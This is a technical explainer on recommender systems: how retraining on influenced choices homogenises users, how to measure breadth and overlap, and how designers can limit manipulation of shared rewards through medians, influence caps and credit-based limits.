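Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, tested whether repeatedly retraining a recommender makes users behave more alike than their tastes justify. They simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items at each step. Each user chose one item per step, based on how much they expected to like it and how high it appeared in their list. The tenth item had to be about six times as attractive as the first to be chosen over it.

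They measured the overlap between two users with the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{\text{number of items that both users chose}}{\text{number of items that at least one of them chose}}$$

Some overlap is desirable, since people with similar tastes should often choose the same things. Chaney and colleagues therefore compared each system with an ideal one based on every user's true tastes, and counted only the difference in overlap as homogenisation.

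When a system was trained only once, the overlap between each user and their most similar user rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When the system was retrained at every step, the overlap stayed above that level and kept growing, with no corresponding benefit to users. This happened with every system except random recommendations.

Users became more alike even with content filtering, which matches the attributes of items to a user's profile and doesn't need other users' choices. Retraining on choices that a system has influenced can therefore make people more alike without any borrowing from other users. Borrowing seems to add to the effect, because among randomly paired users, recommendations based on overall popularity increased overlap the most, followed by matrix factorisation and recommendations based on friends' choices, with content filtering last.

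Users who got the least value from a system, relative to the ideal, also tended to have the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. Homogenisation may have caused their losses, or a poor model of unusual tastes may have caused both the losses and the overlap. Either way, high overlap is a reason for a designer to check on a user.

### Evidence from real users

Recommendations aren't always the reason real users' choices narrow. Nguyen (2014) describes a study of people who rated films on MovieLens over a long period. The researchers left out each person's first 15 ratings and those from the following three months, then divided the rest into blocks of ten. They used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were.

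Both the recommendations and the films people rated became narrower over time, but less so for people who followed recommendations in at least half of their blocks than for people who never followed them. Nguyen suggests that narrowing is a natural part of developing preferences, and that recommendations can slow it. However, users chose whether to follow recommendations, so curiosity about unfamiliar films could explain both their use of the recommendations and their wider range. The comparison also looks only at variety within each person's films, and people can each keep a wide range while becoming more like one another.

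Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, avoided self-selection by running a randomised experiment at a large North American retailer. It covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Some customers saw recommendations from a collaborative filter and others saw none. The recommendations made total sales more concentrated across a wide range of product categories. A filter based on purchases had a larger effect than one based on product views.

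The variety that each customer bought did not always fall, and could rise. Customers explored new kinds of products, but similar customers explored the same ones. Sales of niche products grew, but less than sales of popular ones. If a niche product's sales rise from 10 to 12 while a popular one's rise from 100 to 150, the niche product's share of the two falls from 9.1% to 7.4%. A seller would therefore see an improvement or a decline depending on whether they looked only at sales or only at market share.

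Holtz and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Spotify. For two weeks in 2019, they recommended ten podcasts to each of 852,937 subscribers who had never streamed one there. One group got personalised lists, based mainly on the music each person listened to. The comparison group got the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same age group, gender and country.

Personalised lists increased podcast streams by 28.9%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the variety of categories per person was 11.5% lower with personalised lists, and a measure of how much listeners differed from one another was 6.0% higher. Variety was also 3.3% lower among podcasts that people found elsewhere in the app, but the differences between listeners there did not change significantly. Part of the fall in variety could have come from the new listeners that personalised lists attracted, but the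 researchers also estimated a fall among people who would have listened with either list.

Another concern about filter bubbles is that they change people's opinions. In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people got either balanced or politically slanted recommendations on a video site that imitated YouTube. The slanted recommendations had only limited effects on people's views about policy. This is evidence against the claim that brief exposure to slanted recommendations readily polarises people. It doesn't rule out slower effects, and opinions about policy are a different outcome from the range of things a person chooses.

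### Why the field experiments disagree

Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict between their findings and Lee and Hosanagar's to differences in algorithms, settings and measures. Lee and Hosanagar looked at sales of individual products. The main Spotify results concern 13 broad podcast categories, and two people can listen to the same categories without listening to any of the same podcasts.

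The comparison groups probably matter as well. Lee and Hosanagar compared collaborative recommendations with none, while Holtz and colleagues compared personalised lists with lists of popular podcasts. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, sales were more concentrated with the standard collaborative filter (Gini coefficient 0.81) than with no recommendations (0.72), but less concentrated than with a list of the five best-selling products (0.85).

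Neither field experiment isolates the influence of neighbours. At the retailer, recommendations showed customers extra products, which could affect their purchases regardless of whose choices the recommendations were based on. On Spotify, both lists relied on other people's behaviour, one through a personalised prediction and the other through the behaviour of a broad demographic group. Chaney and colleagues separated the sources of influence more cleanly, but only for simulated users.

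The Spotify experiment also couldn't show what happens over repeated rounds, because the researchers calculated both lists from earlier data and never updated them. Each user's list also disappeared once they had streamed or followed a podcast. Chaney and colleagues' results suggest that the larger effects come from retraining.

### Where newer recommenders start

None of these experiments studied an agent trained on a collaborative reward, but tests of recommenders built on language models show how concentrated their suggestions can be before the feedback loop begins. *Echoes in Filter Bubble* divides products into the most popular fifth and the remaining four fifths. One such recommender, LC-Rec, made 24,772 suggestions, and only 560 were from the less popular group.

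Larger language models reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When LC-Rec's model grew from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, the average popularity of its top ten suggestions fell by a third. The hit rate for less popular products rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, still far below the overall rate of 11.7%.

The paper's own method, Ghost, changes how the model names less popular products and penalises it for suggesting similar popular ones instead. It raised the number of less popular suggestions from 560 to 9,400. It also made suggestions less accurate overall, lowering the hit rate from 10.5% to 10.2% for musical instruments and from 9.4% to 8.4% for video games.

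Language models differ in how strongly they show this bias. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) cites a test on films in which a simple recommender based on a general-purpose language model showed less popularity bias than conventional systems. The designer therefore needs to measure each agent's initial bias.

### Measuring breadth and overlap

For breadth, the designer can use the measure from the Spotify experiment, Shannon entropy:

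$$H = -\sum_c s_c \ln s_c$$

Here $s_c$ is the share of a person's choices in category *c*. The value $e^H$ is easier to read because it gives the number of equally common categories that would produce the same variety. If Ana's last ten outings were five gardens, three galleries and two restaurants, her breadth is 2.8 categories. If her next ten are eight gardens, one gallery and one restaurant, it falls to 1.9.

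Breadth depends on how many choices a person has made, since someone with a single outing always scores 1. Measuring breadth over blocks with equal numbers of choices, as in the MovieLens study, solves this problem. The designer should also calculate breadth separately for what the agent offers and what the user chooses. If the offers narrow while the choices stay broad, users are finding other things for themselves.

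The Jaccard index can measure overlap between real users as well as simulated ones. If Ana and Ben each visited ten places and had four in common, their overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. With six in common, it would be 0.43. The designer should pair each user once with a close neighbour and once with a random user, and keep the same pairs over time. If overlap rises only between neighbours, groups of similar users are converging on the same choices. If it also rises between random pairs, the whole population is converging.

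The variety of the agent's first suggestions is worth measuring separately, because a check of longer lists can miss most of the narrowing. This matters especially if the agent acts on its first suggestion without asking. In Li and colleagues' Beauty experiment, training on the collaborative score reduced the share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's top ten only from 43.6% to 40.4%, but it reduced the number of different items in first place by more than a third.

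### Keeping a comparison group

If Ana's breadth falls, she may have found out what she likes, as Nguyen suggests. To tell this apart from an effect of the reward, the designer can assign a random group of users to an agent whose personal reward uses no neighbours' choices. Everything else should stay the same, including the general-quality reward, the available options and the screen layout. Otherwise the comparison has the same weakness as the retail experiment.

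The designer should also keep the comparison group's choices out of the other users' interaction graph during the test. Those choices come from people the collaborative reward has not influenced, so including them would weaken the loop and make its effect look smaller.

An experiment doesn't need many users to detect a change in breadth. In the Spotify data, entropy had a standard deviation of about 0.48 across listeners, and personalised lists lowered entropy by about 0.07. An experiment with roughly 730 active users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many users.

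People in the comparison group may get worse suggestions. On Spotify, 1,000 users with the less personalised list streamed about 22 fewer podcasts (22%) over the two weeks than 1,000 users with the personalised one. Streams don't show whether listeners were glad to have found the podcasts, so the designer should collect satisfaction ratings from both groups, with other people's ratings hidden. If the collaborative reward makes people more alike without making them more satisfied, there is little reason to keep it in its current form.

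### Offers that do not depend on neighbours

A comparison group can reveal the loop, but the other users are still in it. Chen and colleagues list random data as one way to break it. The assistant could choose one suggestion in twenty at random from the places that fit Ana's request, whatever her neighbours did. It should first exclude places that are closed or too expensive, then present the random choices as options and never book them on its own.

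Suppose people accept 30% of ordinary suggestions and 10% of random ones. Replacing one in twenty ordinary suggestions with a random one would lower the overall acceptance rate from 30% to 29%. Random suggestions would do more harm in tasks where a poor suggestion wastes a day or a lot of money, so the designer might limit them there to cheap and reversible choices.

Random suggestions can correct the error in the garden and tour example. If the assistant chooses its suggestion at random, 85% of people will choose the garden when it suggests the garden and 35% when it suggests the tour. The difference, 0.5, is the acceptance rate *r*. Dividing 0.35 by 1 − *r* gives 0.7, the share who would choose the garden without any suggestion. With 200 random suggestions of each option, the standard error of *r* would be about 0.04.

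A catalogue has far too many pairs for the designer to test them all this way. The best pairs to test are those whose order flips when the designer removes a neighbour, since the user's own data provide little evidence about them.

For ordinary suggestions, the system should record how likely it was to offer each option. The designer can then weight each choice by one divided by that probability, so that choices of rarely offered options count for more. Choosing an option offered 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.25, and choosing one offered 5% of the time gets a weight of 20. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make users both better off and less alike. However, large weights make the reward noisy, because one accidental choice of the rarer option counts as much as sixteen choices of the common one. Capping the weights reduces this noise but leaves some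 of the loop's influence in place.

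## Guarding against people who manipulate other users' rewards

The checks described so far assume that people choose what they want, even if the crowd sometimes influences them. But anyone who knows that an assistant learns from its users can choose things in order to change what it learns. A hotel owner might do this to get bookings from strangers, while a reader might only want better suggestions for themselves. The designer needs to tell these cases apart, because a defence against one can be useless against another or harm honest users.

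### Fake profiles, campaigns, exaggeration and self-shaping

Some manipulators create fake profiles. Van Roy and Yan, in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering*, give the example of a vendor who opens many accounts and uses each to rate their own product highly and competitors' products poorly. Manipulators can also have motives other than money. In 2002, somebody manipulated Amazon's system so that people who viewed an evangelist's spiritual guide got a recommendation for a gay sex manual. Van Roy and Yan found that nearest-neighbour methods are especially easy to manipulate. CoPL, for example, can give a new user's best match 87% of the weight, so a fake account whose answers resemble Ana's could supply most of her reward.

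In an organised campaign, real people use their own accounts to promote or bury something together, whatever they think of it themselves. Labellers, who supply comparisons for training, may also exaggerate their real preferences to move a shared reward further in their direction.

Some people only want to shape their own feeds. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of social media, streaming and music platforms. Sixty-eight had deliberately interacted with something to get more of it in their own recommendations, and 62 had avoided something to get less of it. Thirty-two had used one of these tactics to influence other people's feeds. Most of those who interacted with items for this purpose wanted to promote sources they liked or morally supported, while those who avoided items often wanted to stop harmful content from spreading.

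Because the sample is small, the true share of people who try to influence others could be from about 24% to 42%. The survey also measured whether people had ever done this, not how much of a system's data they affect.

Self-shaping can affect strangers too. If Ben taps on every garden he sees because he wants his assistant to show him more of them, the interaction graph records his taps as ordinary choices. Ana is his neighbour in the graph, so she may get more gardens as well, although Ben never meant to influence her.

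### Campaigns that help a neglected group

Influencing another user's reward isn't always harmful. In the earlier example, a rank-one model kept the preference of the eight users who wanted A and erased that of the two who wanted B. Fedorova and colleagues study when a campaign by the majority can restore a minority preference erased in this way.

In their model, the system learns only patterns whose strength, measured by the singular value, exceeds a threshold. In the example, the pattern for A has a strength of √8, or 2.83, and the pattern for B has a strength of √2, or 1.41. With a threshold of 1.5, the system doesn't learn the pattern for B and recommends A to everyone. Suppose four of the eight users who like A now rate B 0.5, although they have no interest in it. The weaker pattern's strength rises to 1.52, so the system learns both patterns. The two users who like B now get B, and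 the other eight still get A because they rated it higher.

The campaign would fail if all eight joined it. Liking A and liking B would then look like parts of one taste, so the weaker pattern's strength would drop to 1.24 and the two users would get A again.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that a campaign works if its members rate the neglected item below their own favourites and

$$\alpha^2 < \min(\sigma^2,\; m\eta^2 + b) - \eta\, v\sqrt{p}$$

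Here $\alpha$ is the threshold, $\sigma$ is the strength of the majority's weakest pattern, and *b* is the sum of the squared genuine ratings of the neglected item. The campaign has *m* members, each of whom rates the item $\eta$. There are *p* popular items, and *v* is the largest total rating the members give to any one of them.

Suppose there are 16 popular items with 25 fans each, and one fan of each item joins a campaign for B with a rating of 0.9. The condition holds for any threshold up to 3.37. If all 16 campaign members were fans of the same item, *v* would be 16 instead of 1 and the condition would fail at every threshold. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the campaign by four fans of A worked without meeting it.

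The researchers also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers keep lists of books. They trained a small language model on 85,238 users to pick two books out of four for each reader. In 149 test cases, the reader had put a book by one of ten little-known authors on their shelf. Without a campaign, the model recommended that book in 47 of these cases. They then altered the training data so that 80% of the readers of popular books added one of these authors' new books to their shelves and interacted with an older book by one of them. The number of correct recommendations of these authors' books rose to 145, while overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

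Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller campaigns to work but did not test them. The small loss of accuracy is also weak evidence about unwanted suggestions, because the main test used random books as the wrong answers, and these would rarely include a promoted title.

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), much smaller groups of fans effectively promoted a new song by adding it to each of their playlists. The researchers took a recommender that the streaming service Deezer has used and trained it on 980,000 Spotify playlists. They measured amplification, the share of other playlists that were recommended the song divided by the share of playlists that the fans controlled.

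When the fans had about 0.025% of the playlists, amplification reached 25, so the system recommended the song for roughly 0.6% of other playlists, 40 times as often as an average song that was in equally many playlists. With 0.1% of the playlists, amplification was 16.4 when the fans used song statistics to choose where in each playlist to put the song, and 3.4 when they chose at random. Putting it in the same position in every playlist had almost no effect.

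Other musicians lost little. Even when fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new recommendations displaced a song that the listener would have found relevant, and the losses were not concentrated on any particular artist. But the researchers did not test whether listeners wanted the promoted song. They warn that an already popular artist, or one person with many playlists, could use the same method. A filter for suspicious profiles would have little to detect because each playlist changes by only one song.

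The designer therefore can't use a campaign's success in changing recommendations to decide whether to stop it. If fans of a small moss garden lead Ana's assistant to suggest it and she enjoys it, they have corrected an omission in her reward. A campaign for a bad hotel could change her recommendations just as much and leave her with leakage. The designer can't use engagement figures to distinguish the two either, because the campaigners' activity raises them in both cases.

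### Why exaggeration works in a shared reward

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, which is not true of ordinary RLHF. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators have a reason to misreport once they understand how a system combines their answers.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example with two labellers. In travel terms, one cares only about gardens and the other only about food. The agent can offer the pair either a mixed day or a garden day, and it picks the plan with the higher total value.

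| | Garden lover | Food lover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed day, honest reports | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Garden day, honest reports | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Mixed day, if the garden lover claims to dislike food | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garden day, if the garden lover claims to dislike food | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, they get the mixed day. The garden lover can get the garden day instead by pretending to dislike food, which raises their own true value from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the food lover's to zero.

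With more labellers, the damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for one published method, a single strategic labeller can reduce the average value from nearly the maximum to almost nothing. In their construction, this labeller exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

Without further assumptions, any fully strategyproof method with *k* labellers may achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible average value, or a tenth with ten labellers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed labeller or always choose between the same two options. In the worst case, the other labellers all want the opposite of what that labeller wants, or both options are nearly worthless.

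Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this limit by adding assumptions. Their method estimates each labeller's reward separately, takes the median of the estimates for each feature, and allows for uncertainty by judging every policy on its worst plausible value. With high probability, labeller *i* can gain no more by misreporting than

$$C\,\kappa_i\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons per labeller, *C* is a constant and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The factor $\kappa_i$ is larger when the labeller's comparisons cover the agent's possible behaviour poorly. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the possible gain, so the method is approximately strategyproof.

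The guarantee holds only if each reward is a weighted sum of known features and the agent can adjust the average amount of each feature independently. The travel example fails the second condition because no plan offers 0.75 of gardens and 0.5 of food. If one did, the garden lover would have no reason to lie about food.

The method also needs a lot of data from each person. One term in the bound on lost value grows in proportion to $k/\sqrt{n}$, where $k$ is the number of labellers and $n$ is the number of comparisons from each. If the number of labellers doubles, each must provide four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same. Designers of personal rewards lack such long records.

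Another approach is to limit what people can exaggerate. Someone who mildly prefers one response will sometimes choose the other, but they can appear to have a much stronger preference by choosing their favourite every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule in the limit where labellers can misstate only which response they prefer, not how strongly.

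### Letting each user decide alone

A personal reward can avoid most of this conflict. The 1/*k* limit arises because one policy has to serve *k* people who disagree. If the assistant learns Ana's reward only from her own answers, *k* is 1 and the limit disappears. Other users can't change her reward through the interaction graph, and if she answered falsely, the assistant would only serve her worse. In voting theory this arrangement is a dictatorship, but it affects only Ana's own assistant.

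Protecting users this way makes learning less data-efficient. In the earlier shrinkage example, using only a user's own data doubles the average error at four observations but makes little difference at a hundred. A designer can therefore use this protection for long-standing users, but the added error may be too large for new ones.

Borrowing also gives honest users a reason to exaggerate. In the same example, shrinkage halves Ana's one-point preference for late starts after four observations. If she answers as though her preference were two points, the estimate averages the correct one point. But her exaggerated answers also enter the rewards of everyone who has her as a neighbour, so her attempt to correct her own reward can change theirs.

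Using only Ana's own data doesn't remove every problem. The assistant still runs on a language model that many people may have helped to train. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user's feedback can change a shared model for everyone. Ana may also avoid a karaoke bar that she would enjoy once, because she fears getting karaoke suggestions for months. The assistant can reduce this incentive by letting her mark a choice as an exception.

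### Replacing the mean with a median

For new users, the designer will usually still want to borrow from neighbours, but can limit what a manipulator gains. The simplest change is to combine the neighbours' values with a median instead of a mean.

Suppose five honest neighbours prefer a late morning in the garden to the market tour by 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 points. A tour operator adds a fake neighbour with a value of −5. The median stays at 0.3, but the mean falls from 0.3 to −0.58, which lowers the predicted chance that Ana chooses the garden from 57% to 36%.

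| Fake neighbours at −5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | −0.58 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −1.21 | 0.30 |
| 3 | −1.69 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −2.06 | 0.20 |
| 5 | −2.35 | −2.40 |
| 6 | −2.59 | −5.00 |

As long as honest neighbours are in the majority, the median stays within the range of their values. The operator then gains nothing by changing the fake value from −1 to −5, and an honest neighbour can't raise the median by claiming 4 instead of 0.4. The median fails when there are equal numbers of fake and honest neighbours, and it gives a worse result than the mean when fakes are the majority.

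A median also discards genuine strong preferences. If three neighbours prefer the garden by 0.1 points and two prefer it by 2 points, the mean is 0.86 and the median is 0.1. The median is the better estimate if Ana resembles the three, but it is much worse than the mean if she resembles the two.

Embeddings need more care because each neighbour has a list of numbers instead of one value. Taking the median of each number separately gives a result that depends on the choice of axes, even though rotating all user and item embeddings together leaves every score unchanged. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the neighbours' embeddings, doesn't depend on the axes. According to *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021), it is not strategyproof in general, but it is approximately strategyproof with high probability when there are enough voters.

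### Capping each neighbour's pull

A neighbour with more than half the total weight decides the result of a weighted median, and CoPL's best match could have that much. The designer should therefore also cap each neighbour's weight, for example at 10%.

Capping each neighbour's weight isn't enough to protect a weighted mean. If honest neighbours average 0.3 and one fake neighbour with 10% of the weight reports −5, the mean is −0.23. If the system also limits reported values to between −1 and 1, the mean is 0.17. Ten fakes at the maximum weight would still control the whole estimate. The weight cap also reduces the influence of an honest neighbour who happens to match Ana almost perfectly.

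Little-known items are a harder case, because there may be no honest majority to protect. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, point out that a single malicious voter can set an ordinary median at will if nobody else has rated the item. They propose a regularised median, the value *z* that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|$$

where $\theta_n$ is the value from voter *n*. The expression on the left pulls the result towards zero, and each voter can change the result by at most *L*.

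With *L* = 0.1, the five honest neighbours in the garden example still give a result of 0.3. Adding one fake account at −5 lowers it to 0.2. If the fake account is the only voter, the result is −0.1 instead of −5, and it would take fifty such accounts to reach −5. The protection also lowers results for obscure places that people really do like. A single honest neighbour with a value of 0.3 produces a result of only 0.1, and it takes three to reach 0.3.

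Allouah and colleagues also describe a capped mean that equals the ordinary mean once enough people have voted. For values between −1 and 1 and the same limit of 0.1 per voter, their condition for the two means to be equal requires 80 voters.

The designer can apply a cap while learning the rewards as well. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2021), in *Strategyproof Learning*, describe Licchavi, a method that learns one model per user and a shared model together. Squared penalties, like those behind shrinkage, make a user's pull on the shared model proportional to their distance from it, so exaggerating fivefold pulls five times as hard. Licchavi instead uses the penalty

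$$\sqrt{\delta^2 + z^2}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\delta_c}{\sqrt{1 + n}}$$

where *z* is the distance between the user's and the shared model on one parameter, *n* is the number of the user's answers and $\delta_c$ is a constant. The pull is $z/\sqrt{\delta^2+z^2}$, which never exceeds 1. With $\delta_c$ = 1 and three answers, a user one point away has a pull of 0.89. Pretending to be five points away raises it only to 0.995. With no answers, the pull at one point is 0.71, so people with little data have less influence.

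Farhadkhani and colleagues define strategyproofness against someone who wants to change a particular stranger's model, which is the threat to Ana, and against someone who wants to change the shared model. Licchavi satisfies these definitions under certain conditions, including that each parameter can be learned separately. In general, it is not guaranteed to be strategyproof for a small group, but they show that it is approximately strategyproof with many users.

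One approach limits each person's influence instead of deleting outliers, because deletion can silence minorities. Someone who hates early starts in a city of early risers looks like an outlier, and so does a tour operator's fake account. A cap lets the honest person keep some influence and stops the operator from gaining more by exaggerating.

None of these methods protects Ana if fake accounts greatly outnumber her honest neighbours, but her own data can. Efron and Morris's cap, introduced earlier to protect unusual users, keeps a borrowed estimate within one standard error of the user's own. In the shrinkage example, the two can differ by at most 0.5 points after four observations and 0.25 after sixteen, however many fake accounts there are. The cap does not protect a new user with no observations.

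### Limiting the influence of new accounts

Capping each account's influence works only if accounts are hard to get, and they often aren't. Allouah and colleagues mention that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years. A designer can therefore require accounts to earn their influence.

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes the Influence Limiter, an algorithm that Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007. When a neighbour rates an item, the system records how much the rating changes its prediction for Ana. If Ana later rates the item herself, the system checks whether the neighbour's rating made the prediction more or less accurate, and raises or lowers the neighbour's credit accordingly. The neighbour's next rating can do no more damage than their accumulated credit plus a small starting allowance of *c*/*n*, so all *n* fake accounts together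 can cause a net increase in error of at most *c*.

With *c* = 1 and *n* = 100, each new account starts with an allowance of 0.01. An account can build up credit with accurate ratings and then use it to promote a bad hotel, but its earlier help offsets the damage. Herding, or repeating what the system already predicts, earns no credit because it doesn't change the predictions.

Honest newcomers start with the same small allowance, so the system loses some of the information in their ratings. Resnick and Sami prove that the loss per honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(*n*/*c*). With *c* = 1, preparing for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 doubles this bound. They also prove that any equally robust method must lose a comparable amount in the worst case, because an informed newcomer and a random guesser look alike until they have rated many items. Therefore, no useful recommender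 can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts in this sense.

A personal reward makes the problem harder, since only Ana's ratings can show whether a neighbour was helpful to her. With only four ratings from Ana, hardly any neighbour can earn credit. The designer could calculate credit for a group of users instead, but people with unusual tastes would then earn little, even if their ratings are the ones Ana needs. The Influence Limiter also measures only the immediate change in a prediction, so it misses ratings that mislead the system later.

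Tournesol, a site where volunteers compare videos, gives newcomers some influence from the start. *Solidago* (2022) describes how the site adds up the trust scores of everyone who compared an item and calculates how much extra influence it can tolerate from untrusted accounts. The site then sets a minimum voting right that keeps their total within that limit. Suppose the limit is two full votes and four newcomers with no trust score have compared an item. Each gets half a vote. If 96 fake accounts join them, each of the 100 accounts gets 0.02 of a vote. The fake accounts together get 1.92 votes, which is within the limit, but the four honest newcomers' combined influence falls from two votes to 0.08.

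Requiring agreement between different kinds of people does not fully prevent manipulation either. X's Community Notes publishes users' fact-checking notes when raters with different viewpoints find them helpful, and infers those viewpoints from their past ratings. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) found that coordinated accounts could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the publication threshold with fewer than ten ratings each. X has deployed an additional filter developed in that work, which is based on a sample of the population. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulates the opposite attack, in which a minority of raters deliberately mark down helpful notes.

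Manipulators can also adapt as they watch a system learn. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits on the damage they can do and uses those limits to balance robustness against ordinary performance. So far the method covers only estimating averages and simple linear classifiers, which are far less complex than a reward model for text.

People with rare tastes are the least protected under all these schemes. Five fake accounts are enough to defeat the median of a neighbourhood of five, while a neighbourhood of 5,000 would need 5,000. Strict caps and slow trust-building protect the small neighbourhood, but they also limit the influence of the few honest people whose choices could help. They would also weaken the campaign that brought little-known authors to the readers who wanted them.

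For these users, the designer can apply the earlier neighbour-removal test to all accounts created in the past month. If a pair of options changes order, honest newcomers may have supplied something useful, or somebody may be manipulating the reward. Before the assistant books anything that depends on such a pair, it should ask Ana which option she prefers.
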